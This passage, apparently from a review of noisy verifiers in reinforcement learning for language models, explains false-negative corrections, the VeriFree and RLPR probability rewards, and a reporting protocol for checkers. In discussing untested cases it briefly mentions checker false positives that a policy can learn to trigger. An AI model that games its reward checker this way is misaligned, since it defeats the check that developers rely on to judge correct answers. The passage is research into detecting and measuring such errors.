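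### When one rate doesn't fit

Both corrections assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, which isn't true of a string matcher. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the policy writes "1/2" and "0.5" equally often, the false-negative rate is 50%, and the forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of +0.5 and rejected answers a weight of −0.5. The weights of correct answers average 0, as intended, but the policy still learns to avoid decimals. A correction based only on the verdict and an overall rate can't distinguish "0.5" from a wrong answer, so both get −0.5.

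The gain from 20.4 to 31.2 came from a test that broke this assumption, so the derivation doesn't explain it. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the correction will work for other format errors.

Wrong reference answers break the assumption more seriously, because J can't be above 0 on those questions even if the average over the dataset is high. When Zhu and Kang replaced half of the reference answers with the model's own mistakes, the forward correction and four other algorithms didn't help. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

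### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

VeriFree and RLPR, two methods that Gupta and Joshi describe, use no checker. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the training program then puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer.

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and, after its reasoning, the policy would write 1/2 with a probability of 60%, 0.5 with 35% and a wrong answer with 5%. Under exact matching, the policy samples one answer and gets a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Under VeriFree, the reward is 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but the reward no longer depends on which answer the policy samples, so training is less noisy.

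The average is also wrong by the same amount. The reasoning leads to a correct answer 95% of the time and earns 0.6, because the 35% that goes to 0.5 counts for nothing. The consequences can be worse when VeriFree compares two rollouts:

| Reasoning | Writes 1/2 | Writes 0.5 | Wrong answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, works in decimals | 2% | 97% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Confused, guesses a fraction | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.30 |

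Training would favour the confused reasoning, even though the sound reasoning is right 99% of the time. Gupta and Joshi therefore describe VeriFree as replacing the false positives of model-based verifiers with the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent reference answers should help in principle, but it helped only slightly in VeriFree's tests.

One advantage of VeriFree over exact matching is that its update also makes the reference answer more likely after the reasoning, in proportion to the reward. A policy can therefore learn the reference answer's written form without having sampled it, which ordinary RLVR doesn't allow. The effect is weak at first when the reference answer has a probability of only 2%.

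RLPR averages the probabilities of the individual tokens, whereas VeriFree in effect multiplies them, which makes a large difference for long answers. In the question about the two clocks, the stored answer is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", but a policy that has reached the same answer may be about to write just "stopped". It might then assign the opening "A" a probability of 2%, but assign high probabilities to most of the later words once the sentence has begun. With plausible probabilities for all nine words, the product is 0.002 and the mean is 0.68.

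The mean is much fairer to this policy, but it also gives credit to a wrong one. Suppose a second policy reaches the wrong conclusion that the slow clock is right more often, and gives "stopped" a probability of 5% instead of 90%, with the other words unchanged. The product falls to an eighteenth of its former value, but the mean falls only to 0.59, because most of it comes from common words that any answer would contain.

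Even so, RLPR separated correct from wrong responses well on general questions. Its ROC-AUC against human labels was about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For a checker that outputs only 1 or 0, it equals (1 + J)/2, so 0.61 corresponds to a J of 0.22. Probability rewards therefore look most useful where rule-based checking is weakest. They still score correct paraphrases too low, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and they depend on the stored answer being right.

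### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that the same probability-based method scored differently in papers that used different graders, so readers can't compare such results unless the papers name the grader. Under their protocol, papers should report the checker's name, version and settings, which Xin also wants reported. Papers should also report how often the checker returns a verdict and separately describe the grader used for the final evaluation.

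Developers can measure the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. Rates from another audit aren't a substitute, because they depend on how a particular policy writes and can change as it learns to avoid rejected forms. The amount of labelling is manageable. If people identify 200 correct answers in a random sample of outputs and the checker rejected 20 of them, the false-negative rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%.

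The protocol includes checking whether errors are random or depend on the response, since an overall error rate doesn't show this. It also includes plotting a more trustworthy reward beside the training reward, and a comparison run that rewards format alone, which helps readers judge how much of a gain depended on rewarding correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also ask developers to audit their reference answers and release the checker's verdicts and code, so that others can find and regrade rejected answers.
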